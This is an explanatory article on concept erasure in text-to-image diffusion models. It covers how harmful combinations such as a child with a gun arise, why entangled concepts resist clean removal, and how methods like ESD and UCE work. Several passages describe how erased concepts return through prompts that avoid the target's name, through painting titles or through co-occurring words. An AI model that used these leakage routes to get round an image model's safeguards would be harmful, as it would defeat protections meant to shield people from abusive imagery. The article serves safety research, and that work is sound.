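# Entangled concepts in text-to-image diffusion models: why removing one concept can leave harmful combinations

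## How does a text-to-image model combine concepts, and when is the combination the harm?

Text-to-image diffusion models turn random noise into an image step by step, guided by a written prompt. A model that can draw a child and a gun, both common subjects, can usually also draw a child holding a gun. A company that offers the model may want to block that combination while still allowing pictures of children and pictures of guns. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) tried to erase this combination in an appendix to *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a study mostly about artists' styles and cartoon characters.

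In this field, a concept is anything a viewer can say is or is not in an image: an object, a kind of person, an attribute, an act or a style. A combination is two or more concepts in the same image. Research on making models safer has mostly dealt with single concepts. Combinations are harder to deal with because of how these models build an image.

### From noise to image

Training starts from images with captions. Software mixes each image with random noise, in a proportion that depends on a step number t:

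noisy image = √α_t × original image + √(1 − α_t) × noise

The image has a faint grain when α_t is close to 1 and is only static when α_t is close to 0. A neural network takes the noisy image, the step number and the caption, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the difference between the predicted noise and the noise actually added.

Generation works in reverse, starting from pure noise. The network predicts the noise in the image, the software subtracts part of that prediction, and the cycle repeats on the slightly cleaner result. The prompt steers these predictions, which create a picture rather than uncover one already present in the noise.

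Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, made the process require much less computation. They first trained a separate network to compress images into a smaller grid of numbers and expand that grid back into pixels, then ran all the denoising on the small grid. Stable Diffusion, the model that Kumari and colleagues edited, works this way. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and change its parameters, whereas a closed-weight model is available only through its provider's service. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), Stable Diffusion's denoising network, a design called a U-Net, has about 860 million parameters, and its text encoder has 123 million.

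The text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), roughly one per word. Stable Diffusion uses the unchanged text encoder from CLIP, a model that other researchers had trained on pairs of images and texts. Researchers also use CLIP to compute the CLIP score, the field's usual automatic measure of how well an image matches a text. Papers scale this score differently, so scores can be compared only within one paper.

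Words influence the picture through cross-attention layers inside the U-Net. Each location in the half-finished image produces a vector called a query. Each word produces two vectors, a key and a value. The layer compares a location's query with every word's key, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and gives the location the weighted average of the words' values. In symbols, with Q, K and V for the stacked queries, keys and values and d for the length of a key:

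attention weights = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = attention weights × V

If a location's query matches the key for "bear" far better than any other key, that location receives mostly information from that word. The weights for one word across all locations form a map over the image. According to *Training-Free Location-Aware Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023), the image will probably show the word's concept where these weights are high.

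Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, showed that the attention maps affect an image's layout. Using Google's Imagen model, they generated a picture of a lemon cake, saved its attention maps, and forced the same maps onto generations of other kinds of cake. The new pictures kept the original layout. When they reused only the starting noise, the new prompt gave a completely different picture. They also found that the image's structure is fixed in the early steps, while the picture is still mostly noise.

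Newer models connect text and image differently, so findings about U-Net cross-attention may not apply to them. According to *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026), Stable Diffusion 3 replaced the U-Net with a transformer in which words and image patches share one attention operation, and FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image developed that design further. Autoregressive models, a separate family, produce an image piece by piece.

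One more mechanism decides how strongly the prompt counts. At every step, the software runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = ε(x) + w · [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

Here x is the current noisy image, c the prompt, ε(x) the prediction without the prompt and ε(x, c) the prediction with it. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect. At w = 1 the result is the prompted prediction, and above 1 it goes past that prediction, further in the direction of the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced the rule in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, where their weight is lower by one. They trained a single network to make both predictions by randomly blanking the conditioning label. A higher weight gives cleaner images with less variety. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) lists DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series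 among the models that adopted the method.

### Adding one concept to another

The bracket in the guidance formula isolates the difference that a prompt makes, and differences can be added. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, gave each concept its own bracket:

combined prediction = ε(x) + w₁ · [ε(x, c₁) − ε(x)] + … + wₙ · [ε(x, cₙ) − ε(x)]

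This operation is called conjunction, or AND. With one concept, it is the same as ordinary guidance. Given a pink sky, a sailboat and a row of overwater bungalows as three separate concepts to combine, the model depicted the bungalows more accurately than it did from a single long sentence.

The sum can work when each concept changes a different part of the image. Suppose an image has only two regions, top and bottom. The "pink sky" bracket changes the prediction by 1 in the top region and 0 in the bottom, and the "sailboat" bracket changes it by 0 in the top and 1 in the bottom. The sum changes it by 1 in both regions, which gives a pink sky above a sailboat. The network only has to predict each part separately, because the parts do not interfere. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for objects that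 occupy separate pixels on an empty background, where each term in effect pastes its own object into the scene.

The justification that Liu and colleagues gave is more general, and it rests on an assumption. They take the concepts to be conditionally independent given the image: once the image is known, learning that it contains one concept says nothing further about whether it contains another. The probability of an image given all the concepts is then proportional to

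p(x) × p(c₁ | x) × … × p(cₙ | x)

By Bayes' rule, each p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c) / p(x). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a diffusion model's noise prediction stands in for the slope of each log probability, which gives the sum of bracketed terms.

The independence assumption is nearly trivial for a finished picture, because anyone can see whether it contains a child and whether it contains a gun. But the sum operates on noisy pictures, and *Diffusion Models with Double Guidance* (2025) points out that independence fails there. For example, if a blurred picture could be either a classroom or a hunting party, learning that it contains a gun changes the odds that it contains a child.

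Bradley and colleagues found a second gap in the derivation, which requires a training distribution where both concepts can occur together. If every training image holds exactly one object, the formula assigns zero probability to an image with one object at lower left and another at upper right. When they tested the formula on models trained on single-object scenes, it often produced no objects. Replacing the general unprompted prediction with a prediction for an empty scene allowed it to produce several objects.

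Liu and colleagues found that their model became less accurate as they asked it to place more objects. They trained it on CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes of simple solids, labeling each image with the position of one object. The model succeeded 86.42% of the time when asked to place one object, 59.20% for two, and 31.36% for three. If the placements succeeded or failed independently at the single-object rate, the figures for two and three would be about 75% and 65%, so the added terms do interfere. The training scenes held up to five objects, so crowded scenes were not new to the model. Some failures mixed up concepts, as when a request for a bear in a red forest produced a red bear.

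People rarely use an AND operator. They type one sentence, and the network processes all of it at once, so the formula shows one way a model could combine concepts but not how often an ordinary model does. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, measured this in small diffusion models that they trained from scratch on simple drawings, controlling every training image. They left out some pairings of attributes and then asked for the missing ones. With four shapes and eight colours, there are 32 pairings. A model trained on 11 of them got the shape right in 93.2% of images of unseen pairings and the colour right in 94.5%. Training on three quarters of the pairings brought both to 100%.

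Other attributes combined less readily. For pairings of shape and position, shape accuracy was 12.9% when training included a quarter of the pairings and 100% when it included three quarters. The models combined shape and number of objects poorly throughout, largely because they drew objects that touched and merged. At a fixed number of images, more distinct pairings raised accuracy, while more copies of the same pairings gave no consistent gain. In a further set of runs, shapes that had appeared with an average of two colours combined correctly with a new colour about 40% of the time, and shapes that had appeared with six or more always did.

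Large collections of web images have this kind of variety. They show children with dogs, bicycles, cakes and umbrellas, and guns with soldiers, hunters, actors and collectors. A model could therefore plausibly draw a child with a gun even if no training image showed the two together. But coloured shapes are very different from photographs, and Sethi and colleagues leave open how far their results carry over to natural images.

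Full-size models do draw harmful pairs. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, tested 13 text-to-image models and found that those that follow prompts more faithfully tend to produce the harmful result more often. FLUX.1 drew the requested concepts for 99.35% of the risky prompts and avoided the harmful result for only 1.57%. Weaker models seemed safer partly because they failed to draw the pair.

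### Harm in a part and harm in a conjunction

If a provider's policy forbids explicit nudity, nudity alone makes an image unacceptable, and a tool that detects or removes that concept solves the whole problem, at least in principle. An image of a child drinking wine is objectionable only because of the combination, since children, wine and drinking are each acceptable on their own. The legal definition of child sexual abuse material also combines two elements, a minor and sexual conduct.

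Zhang and colleagues define this formally, with F(v) = 1 if v is safe by platform policy and human judgment and F(v) = 0 if it is unsafe. The harm comes from the combination when F(v) = 1 for every concept v in the set but F = 0 for the image that combines them. They count a violation only if the image shows all the requested concepts and also carries the unsafe meaning, so that a failure to draw the concepts is not mistaken for a safe image.

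The same harmful idea can be worded in many ways. Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, write a combination of concepts as c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₖ, where ∧ means "and". They use "theme" to mean the idea that a group of differently worded combinations depicts. For example, "kids with wine" and "boys with beer" both belong to the theme of underage drinking. Providers want to block the whole theme, but blocking one combination leaves the others available.

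A list of concepts can also match harmless images. A family dinner where the adults drink wine and the children do not contains a child, wine and drinking, but it does not depict underage drinking. The harm depends on who is drinking, and these models can attach attributes to the wrong object, as in the red bear example.

Removing either concept entirely also removes the combination, since a model that cannot draw children cannot draw a child with a gun. But a provider that objects only to the combination wants the model to still draw children and guns separately, along with everything that involves neither.

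### Three places to intervene

A provider can act on the training data, on the model, or on the prompts that come in and the images that go out.

Concept filtering removes every training image that shows a chosen concept before the model is trained. Applying it to an existing model means retraining from scratch, which Kumari and colleagues call impractical.

Concept erasure, also called ablation or unlearning, changes a trained model, or its generation process, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. In Kumari and colleagues' method, which takes about five minutes per concept, the engineer names a target concept and an anchor concept that the model learns to produce in its place. For example, the model learns to produce an ordinary cat instead of the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat, or a generic painting instead of a Van Gogh. Erasure can result in leakage, where the target returns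 under prompts that do not name it, or collateral damage, where concepts that should have stayed lose quality or accuracy. Neighbour concepts, which are close in meaning to the target, are the natural place to look for collateral damage, such as donkey after the erasure of horse. The underlying difficulty is entanglement, which means that concepts share internal representations, so changing one changes another.

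Some methods leave the parameters alone and alter the prediction at each step. Liu and colleagues defined a NOT operator of this sort, which steers towards a wanted concept and away from an unwanted one:

ε(x) + w · [ε(x, wanted) − ε(x, unwanted)]

The negation operator needs a wanted concept alongside the negated one because "not dark" alone could mean bright or random noise. Negating "child" and "gun" separately would push both out of the picture. A provider that objects only to the pair wants "not both", a weaker condition than "neither" because it allows either concept to appear without the other.

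Filters act outside the model. A prompt filter checks the request before generation, and an image filter checks the result. The provider of a closed-weight model can run both on every request, but whoever downloads an open-weight model decides which filters to run. Nie and colleagues favour erasure partly because it changes the model's parameters, so people who download the model get the change too.

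## Why can the model's concepts not be separated cleanly?

Erasing a single concept from a text-to-image model is difficult because the model does not store each concept in its own place. Concepts become entangled mainly because training images show some things together much more often than others, the text encoder mixes the words of a prompt, every word passes through the same weights, and units inside the network respond to more than one concept.

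### Concepts that appear together in training

A model trained on captioned web images learns what usually appears with a thing as well as the thing itself. In *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025) give the example of ducks, which almost always appear with water, and polar bears, which appear with snow. They traced such associations in attention maps. For the prompt "a howling wolf", the word "howling" influenced both the wolf's mouth and a moon that the prompt did not mention.

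These associations can override a request. When Huberman and colleagues asked for a woman writing with a dart, the model drew a pen instead. Both "writing" and "dart" influenced the area around her hand, but "writing" influenced it more. When they asked for a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday, the first denoising steps laid out a night scene with a moon, and later steps could not undo it.

A concept can also appear without its name. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) collected words, such as "jockey" and "saddle", that often accompany "horse" in captions from LAION, a large collection of web images. They then used these words to write prompts that left out "horse". Stable Diffusion v1.4, before any erasure, drew a horse for 75.5% of these prompts. The equivalent figure for castles was 9.5%. An edit that changes only the response to the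 word "horse" can therefore miss much of what leads the model to draw horses.

Learned associations make some unusual pairings harder to draw but do not rule them out. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, had FLUX.1-dev illustrate 200,000 pairs of words, including pairs that never occur together in the captions of LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images. They found the pictures realistic even for rare pairs.

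### Text encoders that mix words together

CLIP learned to match images with captions, a task it can often solve by checking which things are present and ignoring how they relate. Researchers call this treating a caption as a bag of words. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested CLIP with computer-generated images of two objects. For an image of an orange square and a blue triangle, CLIP had to choose between the right caption and one with the colours swapped. Across three datasets, it chose correctly 50% to 56% of the time (guessing would give 50%).

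CLIP's text and image encoders both keep the information about which colour belongs to which object. Koishigarina and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to read an object's attribute from the text vector alone, and the classifiers were right 99% to 100% of the time on pairings they had not seen in training. Similar classifiers reached 95% to 99% on image vectors. The failure therefore lies in how CLIP aligns texts with images, and a linear adjustment to the text vectors was enough to improve the matching.

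Wang and colleagues cite bag-of-words behaviour as one cause of entanglement in image generators. But Stable Diffusion passes the text vectors to the U-Net rather than matching them against an image vector, and the U-Net could in principle learn to use the pairings they contain. Bag-of-words matching is therefore weaker evidence about image generation than it first appears.

CLIP's text encoder mixes words in another way, which affects the generator directly. It reads from left to right, so each word's vector draws on the words before it but not those after it. In "a child with a gun", the vector for "gun" also carries information about the child. As *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) points out, information from the earliest words accumulates because every later vector contains some of it. *STEDiff* (2026) reports that even one copy of the marker that ends a prompt carries enough of the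 prompt's meaning to produce a similar image.

This mixing also shows up in the generated image. For the prompt "a man riding a bicycle and a woman walking a dog", *STEDiff* found that the attention maps of the two people overlapped, but stayed separate when each half was used as its own prompt. *TIE* (2026) links missing objects and misplaced attributes, like those of the red bear, to the detail that CLIP's text encoder loses. Erasing a concept can also misplace an attribute. In an example from *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026), an existing method removed the car from "a yellow car and a green tree" but moved the car's colour to the tree.

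### Weights shared by every word

Each cross-attention layer turns a word's vector c into a key and a value by multiplying it by two matrices:

key = W_K c, value = W_V c

The layer uses the same two matrices for every word. Many erasure methods edit these matrices so that the target's vector produces the same output as a harmless anchor's. The edit also changes the output for any other vector that points partly in the same direction as the target's.

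Suppose that "horse" has the vector (1, 0) and "donkey" has (0.8, 0.6). The smallest matrix change that redirects "horse" also shifts the output for "donkey", by 0.8 times as much. The output for a vector at right angles to "horse", such as (0, 1), does not change.

An engineer can ask the method to protect a list of concepts. Unified Concept Editing, a widely used method, finds the matrix that best satisfies both demands, redirecting the target and leaving the listed concepts alone. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, prove how far this compromise can fail. Let ΔW be the change to the matrix, c the target's vector and p the vector of a concept to keep. Then

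‖ΔW p‖ ≥ λ ‖ΔW c‖, with λ = (cᵀN⁻¹p) / (cᵀN⁻¹c)

whenever λ is positive. N is the sum of vvᵀ over the target's vector and every vector on the list. If λ is 0.5, the concept to keep moves at least half as far as the target does.

In the example with two vectors, putting "donkey" on the list makes λ zero and protects the concept fully. But there are only as many independent directions as there are numbers in a vector, so if the list is long enough, no edit can redirect the target and fully protect every listed concept. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues propose instead to allow only changes at right angles to every listed vector. This protects the listed concepts exactly, but it doesn't guarantee protection for unlisted ones and can't redirect a target whose vector is a weighted sum of the listed vectors.

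Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar constraint in *HOSE* and still saw spillover. After they erased "tench" (a fish), an object detector found about 11% fewer churches and 11% fewer cassette players in the model's images. They suggest that the edit also suppressed visual features linked to the fish, such as repetitive textures.

### Units that serve several concepts

Some methods find the parts of the network that respond to a concept and switch them off. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues note that removing the neurons associated with one concept can also remove neurons that other concepts depend on.

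A sparse autoencoder is an extra network meant to separate concepts more cleanly. It rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that each feature will stand for one thing. Wang and colleagues tested a method of this kind, SAeUron, by switching off one feature per target concept. With the "horse" feature off, the model was 82.48% as accurate as before on neighbouring concepts such as donkey and pony. With the "dog" feature off, it was only 4.27% as accurate as before on dog's neighbours and 73% as accurate on unrelated concepts.

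Dog's neighbours in this test were puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever. These are all dogs, so one feature unsurprisingly represents them all, and an engineer who wants to erase dogs might want to erase them too. The loss on unrelated concepts is better evidence that the feature represents more than dogs.

The overlap between concepts also varies by layer. Wei and colleagues found that the features of different concepts overlap heavily in the early cross-attention layers and less in the deeper ones. They take this to mean that early layers mostly handle shared textures and edges, while deeper layers handle what is specific to each concept.

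### Measuring the overlap

Wang and colleagues bring these causes together in a geometric account. They run a prompt through the model, record the output of one cross-attention layer at one denoising step, and average it over the image, which gives one vector per prompt. A concept's activation region is the set of vectors from all prompts whose images contain that concept. The entanglement coefficient κ (kappa) is the share of a target's region that other concepts also occupy:

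κ = volume(target's region ∩ all other concepts' regions) / volume(target's region)

Wang and colleagues widen each region by a small radius before comparing them, so that near misses count as overlap. A κ of 0 means the target's region doesn't overlap with any other concept, and a κ of 1 means other concepts cover all of it. They also derive a lower bound on the damage from erasure, and this bound rises with κ.

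The vectors have too many dimensions to compute these volumes directly, so Wang and colleagues estimate κ from samples. They put each concept's name into the same 50 sentences and record the vectors from the middle of Stable Diffusion v1.4's U-Net at step 25 of 50. For each target, they start with ten plausible neighbours and three unrelated concepts as a check. They average each concept's vectors and measure the distance between every pair of averages. A candidate counts as a neighbour if its distance from the target is among the shortest quarter of these distances. The estimate of κ is the fraction of the target's vectors that have at least one neighbour's vector within a set radius, which is the median distance between the target's own vectors.

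| Target | Estimated κ | Neighbours found |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.89 | puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever |
| Bear | 0.82 | grizzly, panda, polar bear, koala, cub |
| Horse | 0.81 | pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra, mule |
| Cat | 0.77 | kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah |
| Castle | 0.27 | fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral |

Five more targets fall within this range: car at 0.83, butterfly at 0.66, tree at 0.63, fish at 0.52 and snake at 0.37. So animals are not the only targets with high overlap, and buildings are not the only ones with low overlap.

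The high values partly reflect the choice of neighbours. Mares alone cover 78% of the horse region, ponies 72% and stallions 66%, but these are all horses. Among other animals, donkeys cover 41%, zebras 30% and mules 22%. Together these three must cover between 41% and 81%. For someone who wants to erase horses and keep donkeys, the relevant overlap may therefore be well below the headline figure, though 41% for donkeys alone is still a lot.

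The ranking of concepts is more reliable than the numbers. The order of the first five targets stayed similar across six layers, but castle's value ranged from 0 to 0.39 and was higher than cat's at one layer. Castle's value rose to 0.77 at step 10 instead of step 25, and it was 0.72 in SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model. The castle figures also conflict. Wang and colleagues report that each of castle's six neighbours covers only 5% to 12% of the region, but also that κ stays at 0.27 with a stricter cut-off that leaves only one neighbour, which is too little coverage to give that value.

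### Does the overlap begin in the text encoder?

If concepts already overlap in the text encoder, a better encoder might separate them. Wang and colleagues used their estimator to measure how much concepts overlap in each of two encoders.

In SDXL's CLIP text vectors, horse, pony, donkey, deer, dog, cat, bear, car and truck each had a κ of 1, while castle had 0. In SDXL's denoising network, κ was 0.72 for horse, 0.68 for car, 0.60 for dog and 0 for the other seven. Concepts that overlapped in the text vectors therefore did not always overlap in the denoiser. These scores compare each concept only with the other nine, which is why castle scores 0 here but 0.72 when its neighbours include palaces and fortresses.

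T5, a language model from Google that FLUX uses as a text encoder, gave the opposite result. Wang and colleagues found a κ of 0 for all five main targets at four depths, because no candidate was close enough to the target to count as a neighbour, which left nothing to compare. At the final layer, the nearest candidates were 1.61 to 2.97 times as far away as the cutoff allowed. T5 does spread these concepts out, but a κ of 0 does not mean that its representations of them are unrelated, since it still placed related concepts, such as dog and puppy or horse and pony, nearest to each other.

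According to *oboro* (2025), FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 combine T5 with CLIP, so the overlap in CLIP could still affect both models. When Wang and colleagues erased concepts from FLUX, neighbouring concepts were damaged far more than unrelated ones, so T5's wider spacing did not protect them.

The overlap could arise in the denoiser, or the denoiser could inherit it from CLIP. Wang and colleagues could not measure κ inside FLUX's denoiser because it has no separate cross-attention layers. A substitute measure came out near 1 even for two concepts as unrelated as an airplane and a teapot. The researchers say their comparison describes the two encoders, and they do not claim to have found the source of the entanglement. A clearer test would compare two models that differ only in their text encoder.

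### Would separate concepts be safe?

According to a theorem in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Ren and colleagues, 2025), an erased concept cannot return when a prompt combines it with other concepts, as long as the concepts are disentangled.

Their argument uses mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let C record whether the prompt contains the erased concept, and let X be the image. If I(C; X) = 0, the image reveals nothing about whether the prompt contained the concept. The theorem states that if this holds, then for any independent concept C′,

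I(C; X | C′) = 0

This means that someone who knows whether the prompt also contained C′ still learns nothing about C from the image. The one reason given in the proof is that C contributes no information, so P(X | C, C′) = P(X | C′), but that equation is what the theorem is supposed to prove.

A small counterexample shows that it can be false. Imagine a model whose prompts may contain "horse", "snow", both or neither, with all four cases equally common:

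| "Horse" in prompt | "Snow" in prompt | Horse in image |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |

Half of the prompts with "horse" produce a horse, and so do half of the prompts without it. Seeing a horse therefore doesn't help you tell whether the prompt contained the word, and the mutual information I(C; X) is 0. The words "horse" and "snow" are also independent. Yet if the prompt contains "snow", you can tell from the image whether it also contains "horse", and the supposedly erased horse returns whenever both words are present.

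The same example disproves a related theorem in the paper, which states that if several concepts each share no information with the image, then together they share none. In the example, the two words together determine the image even though each word alone shares no information with it.

No real model would behave exactly like this one, but it shows that the premise is too weak, because a test that averages over all prompts can miss a concept that returns only alongside certain other concepts. The theorem would be true only if we assumed that the concept has no effect alongside any other concept, which is what it is supposed to prove. Independence between the words of a prompt is also different from separation inside the model. Fu and colleagues define entanglement, but the theorem does not use their definition. They also write that exact independence is rare in practice and that composite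 prompts may still bring out traces of an erased concept.

Even a correct version of the theorem would not apply to images of a child with a gun, because it concerns an erased concept. A provider that objects only to the combination has not erased "child" or "gun" and wants both words to affect the images.

Perfect separation could even make the combination easier to draw. A model that can turn "child" and "gun" on or off independently can draw either one, both, or neither. The sum of concepts described earlier works best when concepts are separated this way, with each changing a different part of the image. To block only images with both, the model has to treat guns differently when a child is present, so the two concepts can no longer be fully independent.

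### Similar concepts and combined concepts

Researchers use "entanglement" to mean two different things. One is overlap between similar concepts, such as horse and donkey, which can make it hard to erase one and keep the other. The other is the link between a combination, such as a child with a gun, and its parts, the child and the gun. Wang and colleagues measured the first kind. Each of their prompts named one concept, so their κ values do not show how hard it would be to remove a combination.

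Their formal definition applies to combinations, but the result is uninformative. Every picture of a child with a gun is also a picture of a child, so the combination's region lies inside the region for "child" and κ is 1 for any model. Their lower bound on damage does not carry over to combinations. Its proof assumes that prompts for other concepts fall in the shared region at a rate of at least κ, so with κ at 1, every such prompt would have to produce a child with a gun or something very close to it. A more useful measure would be the share of the "child" region that the combination takes up. That share is probably small, since most pictures of children contain no guns.

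The tie could matter because all words share the same key and value matrices. Suppose the text encoder gave each word the same vector in every prompt. Cross-attention would then receive the same "child" and "gun" vectors from "a child with a gun" as from two separate prompts. Any edit to the matrices that changed the output for the combination would also change it for the parts.

CLIP's left-to-right mixing provides a way around this. It gives "gun" a different vector after "child" than it has alone, so an edit can target the difference and single out the combination, even though the same mixing complicates erasing a single concept. How well the edit works depends on how different the two vectors are and on how many other contexts for "gun" it has to protect.

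The closest existing measurement concerns recognition. Qu and Xie counted how often pairs of words occur together in LAION-400M's captions, compared with how often they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) adjusts how often two words appear together for how often each word appears, which separates the effect of a rare pair from the effect of a rare word. A CLIP model trained on the same data was then tested on identifying the main object in 200,000 generated images. Its accuracy rose with PMI (correlation 0.97) and was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5% of pairs than for the bottom 5%. The gap was 10 points in real photographs with a small picture of another object pasted in. A larger CLIP model narrowed the gap on the generated images only slightly, from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

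CLIP's ability to recognise a common object depends partly on what appears beside it, but its knowledge of single objects still carries over to new pairings. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP on combinations of objects that never occurred together in its training data, and found that the frequency of the individual objects in that data predicted how well CLIP performed on the combinations.

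Both studies concern how CLIP matches images with text, but Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder. Neither shows what happens to "child" or "gun" when someone erases the combination. The λ of Zhang, Cheng and colleagues could come closer to showing this. If the target is the vector for "gun" in "a child with a gun" and the concept to keep is the vector for "gun" alone, λ would give the minimum amount that ordinary guns must shift when an edit redirects the combination. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested their method on objects and artistic styles, and report no such value for a combination.

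## What is left after a single concept has been erased?

Most erasure methods change how a model responds to a concept's name. The concept can still reappear when a prompt uses a painting's title, a more specific word, or words that usually accompany the concept. Measured reappearance rates range from under 1% to over 90%, depending on the method and how the prompt refers to the concept.

### Three methods from 2023

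Today's methods descend largely from three that appeared in 2023. In the first, concept ablation, Kumari and colleagues trained the model to predict for the target what it already predicts for the anchor. To replace Grumpy Cat with an ordinary cat, they had ChatGPT write 200 prompts containing the word "cat" and used the unedited model to turn these into 1,000 images. They then changed "cat" to "Grumpy Cat" in every prompt. At each training step, the software adds noise to one of the cat images, and the network predicts that noise twice, once with the original prompt and once with the changed one. Training reduces the difference:

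loss = ‖ε(x, "cat") − ε(x, "Grumpy Cat")‖

Here x is the noisy image. Training holds the "cat" prediction fixed and moves only the "Grumpy Cat" prediction towards it. Because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", the edit could also worsen images of ordinary cats, so a second term repeats the model's normal training on the cat images and their original prompts. About 100 training steps are enough.

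The edited model's images of "Grumpy Cat" should follow the same distribution as the original model's images of "cat", so the loss is derived from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Each denoising step draws from a normal distribution with a fixed variance, so the divergence between two steps depends only on the distance between their means, which is determined by the difference between the two noise predictions. Strictly, the "cat" prediction should come from an unedited copy of the model, but Kumari and colleagues used the model being trained to save memory, assuming that its predictions for cats would barely change.

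They also tried a cruder approach, training the model to do badly on pictures of the target. With longer training, the images turned into noise, and the damage to related concepts was greater.

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which needs neither an anchor nor a set of images. The goal is to make an image less likely the more strongly the original model connects it with the target c:

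p_new(x) ∝ p(x) / p(c | x)^η

The number η sets the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule and a logarithm turn this into a goal for the noise prediction, much as they did for adding concepts together:

goal for ε_new(x, c) = ε(x) − η · [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

This is the guidance formula with a negative weight. At each of 1,000 training steps, the model being trained produces a half-finished image from the target's name. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in that image with and without the name. The formula combines the two predictions into a goal, and training moves the prediction of the model being trained towards it.

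Ordinary guidance then multiplies the effect. With η = 1 and a guidance weight of 7.5, the edited model steers away from the target by 7.5 times the bracketed term, provided its unprompted prediction has not changed.

Gandikota and colleagues found that the choice of parameters to train matters as much as the formula. In pictures of cars, the cross-attention layers contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word "car", while the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to each other, contributed either way. ESD-x, which edits only cross-attention, therefore acts mainly when the prompt names the target. It suits an artist's style, which people usually request by name. ESD-u edits the other layers and acts even without the name, and Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for erasing nudity. When they used it to erase Van Gogh's style, it also removed parts of that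 style from pictures in other artists' styles.

The third method replaces training with a calculation. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) describes UCE, which solves directly for new key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers. For each matrix W, it minimises

Σ ‖W cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

The first sum runs over the targets, where cᵢ is a target's text vector and vᵢ* is the output the engineer wants in its place, such as the output the old matrix gives for an anchor. The second sum runs over the concepts to keep, whose outputs should not change. The expression is quadratic in W, so setting its derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

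W = (Σ vᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σ W_old cⱼ cⱼᵀ) (Σ cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The second bracket must be inverted, and according to *Empty SPACE* (2026), a third term in the objective guarantees that the inverse exists. The calculation is fast. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) timed UCE at two minutes and ESD at 44 minutes.

### What later methods changed

All three methods specify the target with a short piece of text, and much of the later work describes the target more fully. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) argues that text alone transfers knowledge of a concept poorly to the image side of the model. Its method, Co-Erasing, adds pictures of the target to the prompt during erasure.

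In Li and colleagues' method, TICoE, a language model writes varied descriptions of the target, and each training step uses a random weighted average of their encodings. The averages came closer to the target's own encoding as the number of descriptions grew, but this improvement levelled off at around 30 descriptions. TICoE also uses features from a reference picture at three sizes, which are meant to separate the target from things that only look like it. It keeps ESD's formula as its training goal and changes only the description that goes into it.

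Other methods, such as AdvUnlearn (2024) and STEREO (2025), train the model to resist inputs that would bring the erased concept back. RECE (2024), a closed-form method, searches for text vectors that still produce the concept and then removes those too.

Closed-form editing has also grown. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes MACE, which combines separately trained add-ons and can erase up to 100 concepts. *Empty SPACE* makes the edited matrices sparse, so that many of their entries are zero. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE works on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, but MACE does not work on autoregressive models.

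Methods that don't change the model's parameters can adjust what they suppress for each prompt, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can omit these methods.

### Titles and context

After Kumari and colleagues replaced Van Gogh's style with generic painting, their model could still produce his Starry Night from the prompt "starry night painting". They had trained it on prompts with phrases such as "in the style of Van Gogh" added, and this prompt has no such phrase. They could erase the painting's title separately once they knew about it. A variant trained on the model's own Van Gogh pictures, instead of its generic paintings, removed famous paintings without this extra step, but did slightly worse on characters such as Grumpy Cat.

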